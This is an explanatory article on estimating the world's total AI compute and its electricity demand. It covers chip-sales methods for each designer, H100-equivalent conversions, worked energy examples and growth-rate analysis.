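# Estimating total annual AI compute and its relation to energy demand

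## What total AI compute is and how it relates to power

Total AI compute is the amount of arithmetic that the world's computers perform, or could perform, for artificial intelligence. Today's AI systems consist largely of billions of stored numbers, and building or using one mainly involves a very large number of multiplications and additions. Engineers call one such operation, on numbers with a fractional part, a floating-point operation (FLOP), and they measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives estimates of around 10²⁶ operations for training a leading language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and around 10¹⁴ for a single chatbot answer.

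Most of this work runs on AI chips, which are processors built for AI work and used in data centres, such as Nvidia's data centre GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Each operation uses a little electricity, which the chips turn into heat, and cooling equipment uses more electricity to remove that heat. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts (GW), close to the peak demand of New York State. A gigawatt is a rate of electricity use equal to a billion watts. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity, and drawing 1 GW for a whole year uses 8.76 TWh.

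No one directly measures the world's total AI computation. The companies that run the chips rarely publish how heavily they use them, so researchers estimate the total from chip sales, satellite images of data centres, company disclosures, electricity statistics and counts of tokens (the short words or pieces of words that a language model processes).

### Capacity, new capacity and annual computation

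People use "total AI compute" to mean three quantities. AI compute capacity is the peak computing power of all the AI chips in existence on a given date. New capacity is the computing power added by chips sold or delivered in a given quarter or year. Annual AI computation is the number of operations the chips carry out in a year. For cars, these would correspond to the cars on the road, the cars sold this year and the miles driven this year.

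Epoch AI adds up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak rate of 8-bit operations (operations on numbers stored in eight binary digits) divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is debatable because chips with the same peak rate can perform quite differently in practice.

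According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier. This implies that they sold roughly 13 million H100e in 2025. Less compute was running than had been sold, because chips take time to get from the seller into a working data centre, a delay known as the deployment lag. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year if the lag was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two.

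Growth rates differ in the same way. The stock tripled in 2025, while Epoch AI calculates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a roughly sixfold rise in 2023. Both figures can be right, but neither measures growth in operations performed, which also depends on how heavily companies used their chips compared with the year before.

Published figures for "total compute" are nearly always for capacity or new capacity, because Nvidia and AMD must report their sales revenue to shareholders every quarter. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) converts that revenue into chip counts using estimated average prices. No comparable disclosure exists for operations performed. The distinction between capacity and operations tends to get lost when the figures are reported. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave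 a figure of more than 15 million H100e for "cumulative global AI compute capacity", but The Decoder's headline, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), left out the word "capacity".

### The two sums

Two multiplications connect the chips to the work they do and to the electricity they use:

Annual computation = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in a year

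Annual electricity = chips × rated chip power × overhead of servers and building × load factor × 8,760 hours

Both are true by definition, so all the uncertainty comes from the factors. The only factor they share is the number of chips, which must be the average number running over the year. When the stock is growing fast, using the year-end number gives a large overestimate. If the stock rises smoothly from about 7 million to 20 million H100e in twelve months, the average is about 12 million, roughly 40% below the year-end number. The count is also uncertain, and the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for an individual chip type is usually about twice the bottom.

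A chip's peak operations per second come from the manufacturer's specifications and depend on how many bits each number uses. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so the same chip can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A count of operations therefore means little unless the number format is known.

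Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak operations that they actually perform, and it is the factor outsiders know least about. Chips sit idle between jobs, and even a busy chip spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. When OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute used in published training runs from the number of GPUs and the days they ran, it generally assumed 33% utilisation, a guess based on the company's experience. Better evidence has appeared since, but it is patchy and differs between kinds of work.

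Rated chip power, often called thermal design power (TDP), is the maximum sustained power a chip is specified to draw, as published by its manufacturer. Total rated power depends on the actual mix of chips, so multiplying the number of H100-equivalents (H100e) by the H100's rated power can give the wrong total. Twenty million H100s would have a combined rated power of 14 GW, but the chips that made up those 20 million H100e come to about 12 GW, if one takes Epoch AI's 30 GW and removes its allowance for everything other than chips.

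That allowance is the overhead factor, and it has two parts. The first covers the other equipment that runs alongside the chips, including ordinary processors, memory, fans, power supplies and the network between servers. The power used by all this equipment and the chips is the IT power. The second part covers cooling and electrical losses, which are added to IT power to give the facility power of the whole data centre. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a PUE of 1.25 means that the data centre uses 25% more power than its IT equipment. Epoch AI multiplied rated chip power by 2.5 to reach its 30 GW but elsewhere calls the total "roughly twice" the chips' rated power, and the true value varies with the servers and the site. Leaving the factor out causes a larger error. The Decoder's article reported that the world's AI chips required "over 10 gigawatts",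 a figure for the chips alone, and a reader who compared it with the 30 GW could wrongly conclude that demand had tripled.

The load factor is the average power drawn as a share of the maximum. Epoch AI's 30 GW figure is based on a load factor of 100%, with every chip running at full power at the same time. Multiplying it by the 8,760 hours in a year would therefore overstate annual energy consumption.

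Load factor, the share of its maximum power that a data centre draws, can differ widely from utilisation, the share of its peak computing speed that it achieves. A chip that is moving numbers in and out of memory draws a lot of power while completing few operations. A data centre can therefore run at 80% of its maximum power and 30% of its peak computing speed in the same hour.

### A cluster of 100,000 H100s

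Suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s for a year. Each has a rated power of 700 watts and a peak rate of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. For illustration, assume an overhead factor of 2, a load factor of 80% and a utilisation of 30%.

The chips alone are rated at 100,000 × 700 W, or 70 megawatts (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt). Doubling that for overhead gives a facility power of 140 MW. At a load factor of 80%, the site draws 112 MW on average, or 0.98 TWh over the 8,760 hours in a year.

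The cluster's 100,000 chips, at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each, have a combined peak of 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At 30% utilisation they perform 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁷ over a year of 31.5 million seconds. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cluster could do nearly four such runs in a year. It could instead answer about 19 trillion chatbot questions, using Ostrovsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations each.

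The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Facility power | Electricity in the year | Operations in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 MW | 0.98 TWh | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation of 10% | 140 MW | 0.98 TWh | 0.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation of 50% | 140 MW | 0.98 TWh | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Load factor of 60% | 140 MW | 0.74 TWh | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Overhead factor of 2.5 | 175 MW | 1.23 TWh | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |
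| Chips arrive steadily through the year (50,000 on average) | 140 MW by December | 0.49 TWh | 0.9 × 10²⁷ |

Plausible errors in the overhead and the load factor move the electricity by a quarter or so each. A plausible error in utilisation moves the computation by a factor of several. (In practice the two sums are a little less independent than the table makes them look, since a chip with no work at all both computes nothing and draws less power.)

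xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis provides a partial check on the overhead factor. Epoch AI lists it at 100,000 H100e on 2 September 2024, and Ostrovsky gives 140 MW for a data centre that xAI brought online in 122 days, apparently the same one. If it is, an overhead factor of about 2 was right for that building. The comparison doesn't test the load factor or the utilisation, because 140 MW is the site's capacity rather than its measured energy use over a year.

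Dividing the computation by the electricity gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per kilowatt-hour here. The number of chips cancels out, leaving the chip's peak speed per watt, divided by the overhead and multiplied by the ratio of utilisation to load factor. So when manufacturers improve the speed per watt, computing power can grow faster than electricity use. Nvidia's B200 of 2024, for instance, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020. OpenAI's data centre power rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, about threefold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year.

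### What the operations are for

Training sets a model's stored numbers by passing huge amounts of data through the model and gradually adjusting the numbers to reduce its errors. Researchers who quote the compute "used to train" a model usually mean the compute used in the final training run, which Epoch AI defines as the run that directly produced the released version.

Experiments are the trial runs, tests and abandoned models that developers use to work out how to build their next model. They take far more computation than the final training runs, which account for less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, according to estimates that Ostrovsky reproduces.

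Inference is the use of a trained model, for example to answer a question or write code. A single answer takes far fewer operations than a training run, but the total rises with the number of users and the length of the outputs they request.

Language models are the best-known use of AI chips, but a total for all AI activity must include much more. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on social networks, used about half of Meta's computing power in mid-2025, according to third-party estimates cited by Epoch AI. Image and audio generators, models of proteins and other biological molecules, and the software that controls robots also run on the same kinds of chip. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

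AI also runs outside data centres. A phone that recognises a face or transcribes speech does so on its own processor, using its owner's electricity. Counts of AI chips exclude this work, as well as AI programs that run on ordinary server processors. Epoch AI's database covers the dedicated AI chips of five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), which Epoch AI estimates make up the large majority of global AI compute capacity.

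### Earlier attempts to measure the world's computing

The best-known census of the world's computers shows how much the total depends on such boundaries. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that general-purpose machines, from pocket calculators to supercomputers, could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown by 58% a year since 1986. Adding the specialised processors inside appliances, modems and graphics cards raised the total to about 2 × 10²⁰, of which general-purpose computers made up only 3%. Most of the rest was in graphics chips, from which today's AI chips developed. Like the two sums above, their method multiplies the number of devices by the performance of each and, where the data allow, by the share that people use. Hilbert and López (2012), in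 *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, call the result installed capacity before that last step and effective capacity after it. The two can differ widely. If every internet subscription in 2007 had run at its promised speed all day, the network would have carried 13.6 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes), but the main lines carried about 0.07.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* took almost the opposite approach. It measured the largest single training runs and explicitly set aside "total bulk compute", because OpenAI considered the compute used for a single model the best guide to how powerful the best models are. It counted operations performed instead of peak speed, and expressed them in petaflop/s-days (10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations), a unit OpenAI likened to the kilowatt-hour. Where a paper described its model in enough detail, OpenAI counted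 the additions and multiplications directly. Otherwise, it estimated the total from the number of GPUs, the days of training and an assumed utilisation. For AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, the direct count gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the estimate from GPU time gave 0.0058. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, roughly a tenfold rise each year.

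That pace did not last. At the Hot Chips conference in 2024, OpenAI's speakers put growth since 2018 at about fourfold a year, according to ServeTheHome, a site that covers server hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives four- to fivefold a year for notable models since 2010. Both rates are faster than the growth of the world's AI compute capacity, which Epoch AI puts at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The compute used in training runs can grow faster than the world's stock of chips for a while if runs take a larger share of the chips, last longer or use the chips more efficiently, but each of those has a limit.

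## Counting chips from sales and revenue

Most figures for the world's AI compute capacity, including the 3.3-fold annual growth just mentioned, are based on one database, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. It covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from the end of that year and the other chip designers from 2024. The basic method is to divide revenue by price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this works, or what replaces it, for each company. It gives the most detail on Nvidia, whose chips make up over 60% of the compute sold.

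### Nvidia: dividing revenue by price

The calculation starts from Nvidia's quarterly accounts, which split data centre revenue into "compute" and "networking". In the financial year that ended in January 2025, compute revenue was $102.3 billion, out of total data centre revenue of $115.3 billion. Compute revenue includes a little software and cloud rental (about $2 billion in 2024), so Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of it came from hardware.

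Next, Epoch AI splits the revenue by chip model. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives give partial information when they present quarterly results. They put sales of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, at $11 billion for the quarter to January 2025 and at "nearly 70%" of data centre compute revenue for the following quarter. Most of the rest came from the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. Epoch AI fills the remaining gaps with simplifying assumptions, treating the H200 as an H100 and setting sales of the L40, a cheaper data centre chip, at zero.

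Prices are the weakest input, because large buyers negotiate them privately. Epoch AI collects press reports and analysts' estimates and turns them into ranges.

| Chip | Assumed price per chip |
|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| H20 (a slower chip for China), 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
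| B200 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 |

The price range for the B200 shows how much these estimates depend on judgement. Nvidia's customers mostly buy the chip in racks of 72. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that a rack cost $3.2 to 3.5 million, or $44,000 to 49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of that price pays for networking, which Nvidia reports separately, and for some racks, part also goes to the other manufacturers that assemble them. Epoch AI therefore reduces the price to between $35,000 and $40,000 and then widens the range at both ends, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

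The count can be too high or too low. If Nvidia sells more complete servers than Epoch AI assumes, some of the "chip" revenue paid for fans and circuit boards, and the method counts too many chips. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than the chips alone, although according to a 2023 article, Nvidia's own packaged servers made up only about 20% of its data centre revenue.

Finally, Epoch AI converts the result to calendar periods. Nvidia's financial quarters end in January, April, July and October, so Epoch AI spreads each quarter's chips evenly over its days and then regroups them by calendar period.

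For example, removing 3% for software and cloud from the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue leaves about $10.7 billion. At $37,000 per chip, near the middle of the range, that is about 288,000 B200s, compared with 323,000 at $33,000 and 254,000 at $42,000. The financial quarter ran from 28 October 2024 to 26 January 2025, and 65 of its 91 days fell in 2024, so about 206,000 of the chips belong to the last calendar quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's table, published in late January 2026, lists 201,198 for that quarter, with a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000. Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, which makes 508,000 H100e.

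### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped four million Hopper chips and six million Blackwell chips by October, excluding China. Huang counted each of the two large pieces of silicon in a Blackwell chip separately, so Epoch AI halves the Blackwell figure to three million. These figures provide a check on Epoch AI's own model, which estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells.

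The Hopper result is about 8% high and the Blackwell result about 15% low. Epoch AI suggests three possible reasons for the gap. It may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, although Nvidia's comments on the split were fairly specific. Buyers may have taken more of the cheaper Blackwell versions, such as standalone B200s and B100s, than the model allows. The assumed Blackwell prices may also be too high. Rounding doesn't explain the low Blackwell result, because 2.54 million packages would be about five million pieces of silicon, and Huang said six million.

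The agreement on Hopper is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate was partly fitted to the number Nvidia disclosed. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found a bug in January 2026 that had made its model use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the estimate of H100s and H200s above Nvidia's number, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, which left the total close to where it was before the fix.

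Blackwell is a better test, and there the model's estimate is too low by more than its stated uncertainty allows. Even if every quarterly Blackwell figure in the January table were at the top of its 90% interval, the total would be 2.97 million, just short of Nvidia's three million. The intervals for Nvidia's newest chips are therefore probably too narrow or too low. Using Nvidia's numbers instead would add about 460,000 Blackwells and remove 300,000 Hoppers, a net gain of about 0.9 million H100e, which is only about 5% of all the compute sold worldwide by then.

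### Google: working backwards from Broadcom

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it makes, and until 2026 it didn't sell them to other companies, so there was no sales revenue to divide by a price per chip. But its supplier Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and orders them from the manufacturer TSMC, does report revenue.

Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and AI networking was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year. Its managers say that custom AI chips make up 65 to 70% of this, or $8 to 8.5 billion. The main customers that year were Google and Meta. Meta's spending with Broadcom (about $987 million) is public because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Epoch AI subtracts it to estimate $7 to 7.5 billion in revenue from Google. For 2025 the same method gives about $12 billion, consistent with the roughly 75% rise in Google's capital spending.

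There is no list price to divide this revenue by, so Epoch AI estimates one by adding up the costs of the main silicon, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the power and assembly hardware. For the TPUv7, these total between $4,600 and $5,500. It then adds Broadcom's gross profit margin, which it estimates at 50 to 65% of the selling price. With a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. Epoch AI's median estimate of the TPUv7's price is $12,000. Two outside estimates are $12,000 and $13,000. A third is $8,000, which would imply 50% more chips for the same revenue than the $12,000 median.

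The mix of chip models matters even more, and the evidence for it comes mostly from conversations with experts. In January 2026, their advice led Epoch AI to conclude that Google switches production from one generation to the next faster than Epoch had assumed. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%, because more of them were now the newer, faster kind.

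Chip counts can be misleading for the same reason. According to the January estimates, Google received about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, with a combined 0.8 million H100e. A year later, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in a quarter, totaling 2 million H100e. Computing power had grown about 2.5-fold while the number of chips had barely changed.

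The method may get harder to apply as Broadcom adds large customers, because each one makes Google's share of the revenue harder to isolate. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, which covers the company's 2026 results, reported that Broadcom had begun shipping OpenAI's first chip as well as a new TPU. HSBC expected Google's share to fall from an estimated 90% or so in 2025 to 78% in 2026.

### AMD, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon

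AMD reports data centre revenue but combines its Instinct AI chips with ordinary server processors. The company has said that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and that one model line passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI interpolates between these figures, then divides by prices ranging from about $10,000 for an MI300X sold in bulk to $25,000 or more for the 2025 models. For 2025, it had to guess what share of data centre revenue came from AI chips. It thinks the share fell to roughly 30% in the second quarter, after the United States restricted sales to China and one model sold poorly.

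Epoch AI had no usable revenue figures for Amazon, so it started from buildings. It estimated that the two campuses Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about a million Trainium2 chips online at the end of 2025. It assumed that these campuses held 70 to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and that Anthropic used 60 to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. One version of the calculation gives a total of 1.9 million chips, with a range from 1.3 to 2.7 million. The database at first used 2.5 million, and according to a note in the January table, Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that the number exceeded 2 million.

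On 5 February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already working. Epoch AI adopted the figure in March, cutting its own estimate by more than 40%. If the campus estimates were right, the two sites held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2 chips, whereas the assumed shares had implied a little over half. Epoch AI leaves out the newer Trainium3 because it lacks data. Its estimates for the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips run from 200,000 to a million, but this range has little effect on the total because each chip has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power.

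The figures for Huawei come from other analysts, who disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department expected only 200,000 chips in total. Epoch AI uses 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, mostly following SemiAnalysis because that firm's work is more detailed. It converts these to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because Bernstein's mix would come to only about 390,000 H100e. Epoch AI itself warns that its intervals for Huawei's unit counts shouldn't be taken too literally.

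Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer that Epoch AI added after the first release, is the only company that publishes its unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from revenue and average price that about 7,000 of these were small chips for devices outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips. At 0.26 H100e each, they add less than 30,000 H100e to a world total of many millions.

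Added up, with Amazon's figure corrected, the estimates give the following totals. Coverage stops at different dates between September and December 2025.

| Designer | H100e sold since 2022 (millions) | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 | Reported revenue and estimated prices, with a partial check from Nvidia |
| Google | 3.1 | Broadcom's revenue, estimated costs and margins |
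| Amazon | 1.1 | Amazon's own count of Trainium2, estimates for older chips |
| AMD | 1.0 | Partly reported revenue and estimated prices |
| Huawei | 0.7 | Other analysts' counts |
| Cambricon | 0.04 | Reported unit sales |

### How wide the errors are

Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to combine its uncertain inputs for most chip designers. The simulation draws a random value for each input from its assumed range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The interval covers the middle 90% of the results.

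The top of an interval is usually about twice the bottom, but the ratio varies considerably. For B300s sold in the third quarter of 2025, the interval runs from 461,000 to 638,000, a factor of 1.4. For Google's TPUv7 in the same quarter, when production had just begun, it runs from 24,000 to 78,000, a factor of more than three.

The world total should be more accurate than most of its parts, since errors for different designers can cancel out. This happened in early 2026, when new assumptions about Google's production added about 0.8 million H100e and Amazon's disclosure removed about 0.7 million. Errors within Nvidia's figures cancel less easily, because a wrong Blackwell price affects every quarter in the same direction. A margin of error of 15 to 20% either way seems reasonable for the compute sold by these designers. A somewhat larger error wouldn't be surprising, since Amazon's and Nvidia's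 own disclosures both fell outside the range Epoch AI had thought likely.

### The world total and its growth

On 8 January 2026, Epoch AI announced a total of more than 15 million H100e. This total did not run to the end of 2025 because Nvidia had published accounts only up to 26 October. Sales from the rest of the year and later revisions raised it to about 20 million.

Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its work on the subject, gives its latest finding on growth, dated 18 November 2026, as a 2.6-fold rise in compute capacity in a year. If that year ended around September 2026, the 16 million H100e sold by September 2025 would have grown to roughly 42 million. Quarterly sales were about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and if they grew 2.5-fold a year, the total would reach about 39 million by September 2026. Both estimates extrapolate from rounded figures, and the second depends on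 a trend that might not have held in every quarter, but a total near 40 million seems likely.

In January 2026, Epoch AI published a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or a doubling every seven months. In October it published a rate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. The lower second figure can give the impression that growth slowed during 2026, but the two rates cover different periods.

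Both rates describe new capacity. The January finding was worded as "total available computing capacity", but Epoch AI fitted its trend line to quarterly sales. If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the total stock ends up growing at that rate too, so the distinction matters only when growth is changing, as it was here. The January line starts in 2022 and so includes the rush to buy H100s after ChatGPT appeared, while the October rate starts after that rush.

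The January data show the change clearly. The table below uses only Nvidia and Google, the two designers with data from before 2024.

| Quarter | H100e sold by Nvidia and Google (millions) | Multiple of the same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | 0.53 | 5.9 |
| Q1 2024 | 0.69 | 5.9 |
| Q2 2024 | 0.82 | 3.4 |
| Q3 2024 | 1.02 | 2.6 |
| Q4 2024 | 1.52 | 2.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 2.14 | 3.1 |
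| Q2 2025 | 2.52 | 3.1 |
| Q3 2025 | 3.17 | 3.1 |

Growth fell by about half during 2024 and then held at around threefold. In the January table, sales by all designers together rose from 0.92 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025. That is 2.6-fold a year, which is less than the recent multiples in the table because it includes the slow middle of 2024. The October rate was therefore already visible in the January data, and most of the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 comes from leaving out the surge of 2023.

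The January rate may also be a little too high, because the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in the first quarter of 2024, which adds a jump to the series. Epoch AI considered the effect minimal because these companies made less than 10% of chips then, but in its own table they account for a quarter of the compute sold in those three months.

It is well established that growth slowed after 2023, but whether it has slowed further since 2024, including within 2026, is an open question. Epoch AI found some evidence of a further slowdown, but it was not statistically significant. The evidence also came between two generations of chip, when Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but its accounts to July 2026 contained no revenue from it.

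### From sold chips to working chips

The database aims to count chips once they are ready for installation, whether or not they are running. Nvidia may record a sale even earlier, when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer and before the final customer receives them.

Epoch AI bases its estimate of the deployment lag partly on figures from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In May 2025 CoreWeave said its chips started earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it said they did so within weeks. The lag also includes any time the chips spend with the server manufacturer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between Nvidia's sale of a chip and its availability to OpenAI.

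The two estimates of chips running at the end of 2025 are the totals sold by the end of September (16 million H100e, a one-quarter lag) and by the end of June (12 million, a two-quarter lag). The faster sales grow, the larger the share of chips a given lag excludes. If the stock triples every year, a three-month lag excludes about a quarter of it and a six-month lag more than 40%. If it grew by only 20% a year, the same lags would exclude about 4% and 9%. With 40 million H100e sold, a one-quarter lag would leave about 8 million not yet running, more than the world had bought by the end of 2024.

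A constant lag changes the size of the working stock but hardly affects its growth rate. In an earlier, Nvidia-only estimate, Epoch AI tried lags of one and six months instead of its usual three, and growth stayed at 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year. If the lag lengthened over time, the working stock would grow more slowly than sales.

Electricity could cause that, because a chip may arrive before its building has a grid connection or enough cooling, and the database counts it the same as a running chip. CoreWeave's figures cover one company's installation times and don't measure how often this happens across the industry. The two-quarter case assumes that none of the roughly 8 million H100e sold in the second half of 2025 was running by the end of December, so chips sitting idle for lack of power would have to be very common to push the working stock below 12 million.

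Chip retirement matters much less. Epoch AI doesn't subtract old chips from the database total, but it did in the Nvidia-only estimate, where it assumed an average life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5. It chose five as a midpoint between two failure records. In a cluster of 18,688 older Nvidia chips observed over six years, each chip failed once every 2.9 years on average. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days implied one failure per chip about every nine years. Engineers can often restart or repair a failed chip, so both figures are lower limits on a chip's lifetime. Changing the average life to three or nine years left the growth rate at 2.3-fold and kept the total between about 3 and 4 million H100e.

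Because the stock has grown so fast, old chips make up little of it. The pre-2024 chips in the January table add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so if all of them had been retired by the end of 2025, the total of 20 million would fall by only 8%. If growth slows, retirements will remove a larger share of the stock.

The Nvidia-only estimate is also a rough cross-check. Its mix of chips comes from a list of known data centres, which covered only about 20% of Nvidia's sales, instead of from comments on earnings calls. It gives about 3.9 million working H100e at the end of 2024. The newer database has 4.7 million Nvidia H100e sold by then, or 3.5 million with a one-quarter lag. The two agree reasonably well, though both start from Nvidia's revenue and would share any error in it.

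### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI thinks the chips missing from its database probably amount to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on limited research into individual companies, the supply of memory and packaging, and the argument that a missing chipmaker as big as AMD would have attracted more notice. Ten per cent would be at most about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025.

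The largest omissions are probably chips that companies design for their own use. Meta announced in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most were probably older versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has released little information about its Maia chip. Epoch AI puts both companies' output far below Google's and Amazon's. OpenAI's chip wasn't shipping in 2025 but will need to be counted from 2026.

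Among companies that sell chips to others, Intel aimed in late 2024 to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi3 chips the following year, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. In mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of unsold Gaudi inventory, so it probably missed that target. Groq, which makes fast chips for inference, told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025, while Nvidia's compute business had $111 billion of revenue in nine months. Cerebras has a large contract with OpenAI, but little is public about how many chips it has delivered.

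The count also leaves out gaming graphics cards, ordinary computers and phones, which can run small AI models but are less suited to the work. Close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centres, so its gaming, professional and car chips combined bring in little revenue compared with its AI chips. Leaving these devices out makes little difference to the estimate of compute available for large models.

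## Adding up different kinds of chip

Epoch AI gives its totals in H100-equivalents because the chips in its database differ too much for a plain count to be useful. Google's TPUv7, for example, performs more than ten times as many operations per second as the TPU v5e, which Google was still buying in 2024. Converting chips to a common unit usually means comparing them on one property, most often arithmetic speed, and ignoring the others. But each new generation of chips improves some properties more than others, so the choice of property affects how large the total is and how fast it seems to grow.

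### Calculating an H100-equivalent

An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an A100 can perform 624 trillion, so an A100 counts as 624 ÷ 1,980, or 0.32 H100e.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | about 390 | 0.2 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 512 | 0.26 |
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 |
| TPU v6e | about 1,840 | 0.93 |
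| Nvidia H100 | about 1,980 | 1 |
| TPUv7 | about 4,600 | 2.3 |

A million TPU v5es therefore add about 200,000 H100e to the world total, the same as 87,000 TPUv7s.

Using the H100 as the unit doesn't affect growth rates, because choosing another chip would rescale every year's total by the same factor. Epoch AI chose the H100 because a number of familiar chips is easier to picture than raw operations per second. For example, 20 million H100e is about 4 × 10²² operations per second.

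Published chip specifications are not always directly comparable. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" rate, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, that is twice the "dense" rate Epoch AI uses. Huawei has published no 8-bit rate for its Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues doubled the 16-bit rate. For the older 910B, published 16-bit rates range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second depending on the version, so the chip counts as 0.28 to 0.40 H100e.

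### Which number format to count

Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because it understands that AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers for inference and that the major laboratories also train with them. Older comparisons mostly use 16-bit operations. American export rules for chips use a third measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and one that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second both score 8,000.

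For most chips the three units give similar ratios, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, but the Siyuan 590 is an exception. In 8-bit operations it has 82% of the A100's speed. One reported 16-bit figure, 345 trillion operations per second, would make it about 11% faster than the A100, and the reported TPP of 4,493 would put it at 90%. If the chip follows the usual rule, those three reports can't all be right, and Epoch AI treats its conversion for this chip as uncertain. Sales of the chip are too small for the discrepancy to matter to the world total.

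Four-bit numbers matter more because companies increasingly run models in that format. The H100 processes 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. A B200 in one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks performs about 10,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which makes it equivalent to five H100s at this precision, instead of the 2.5 in Epoch AI's count.

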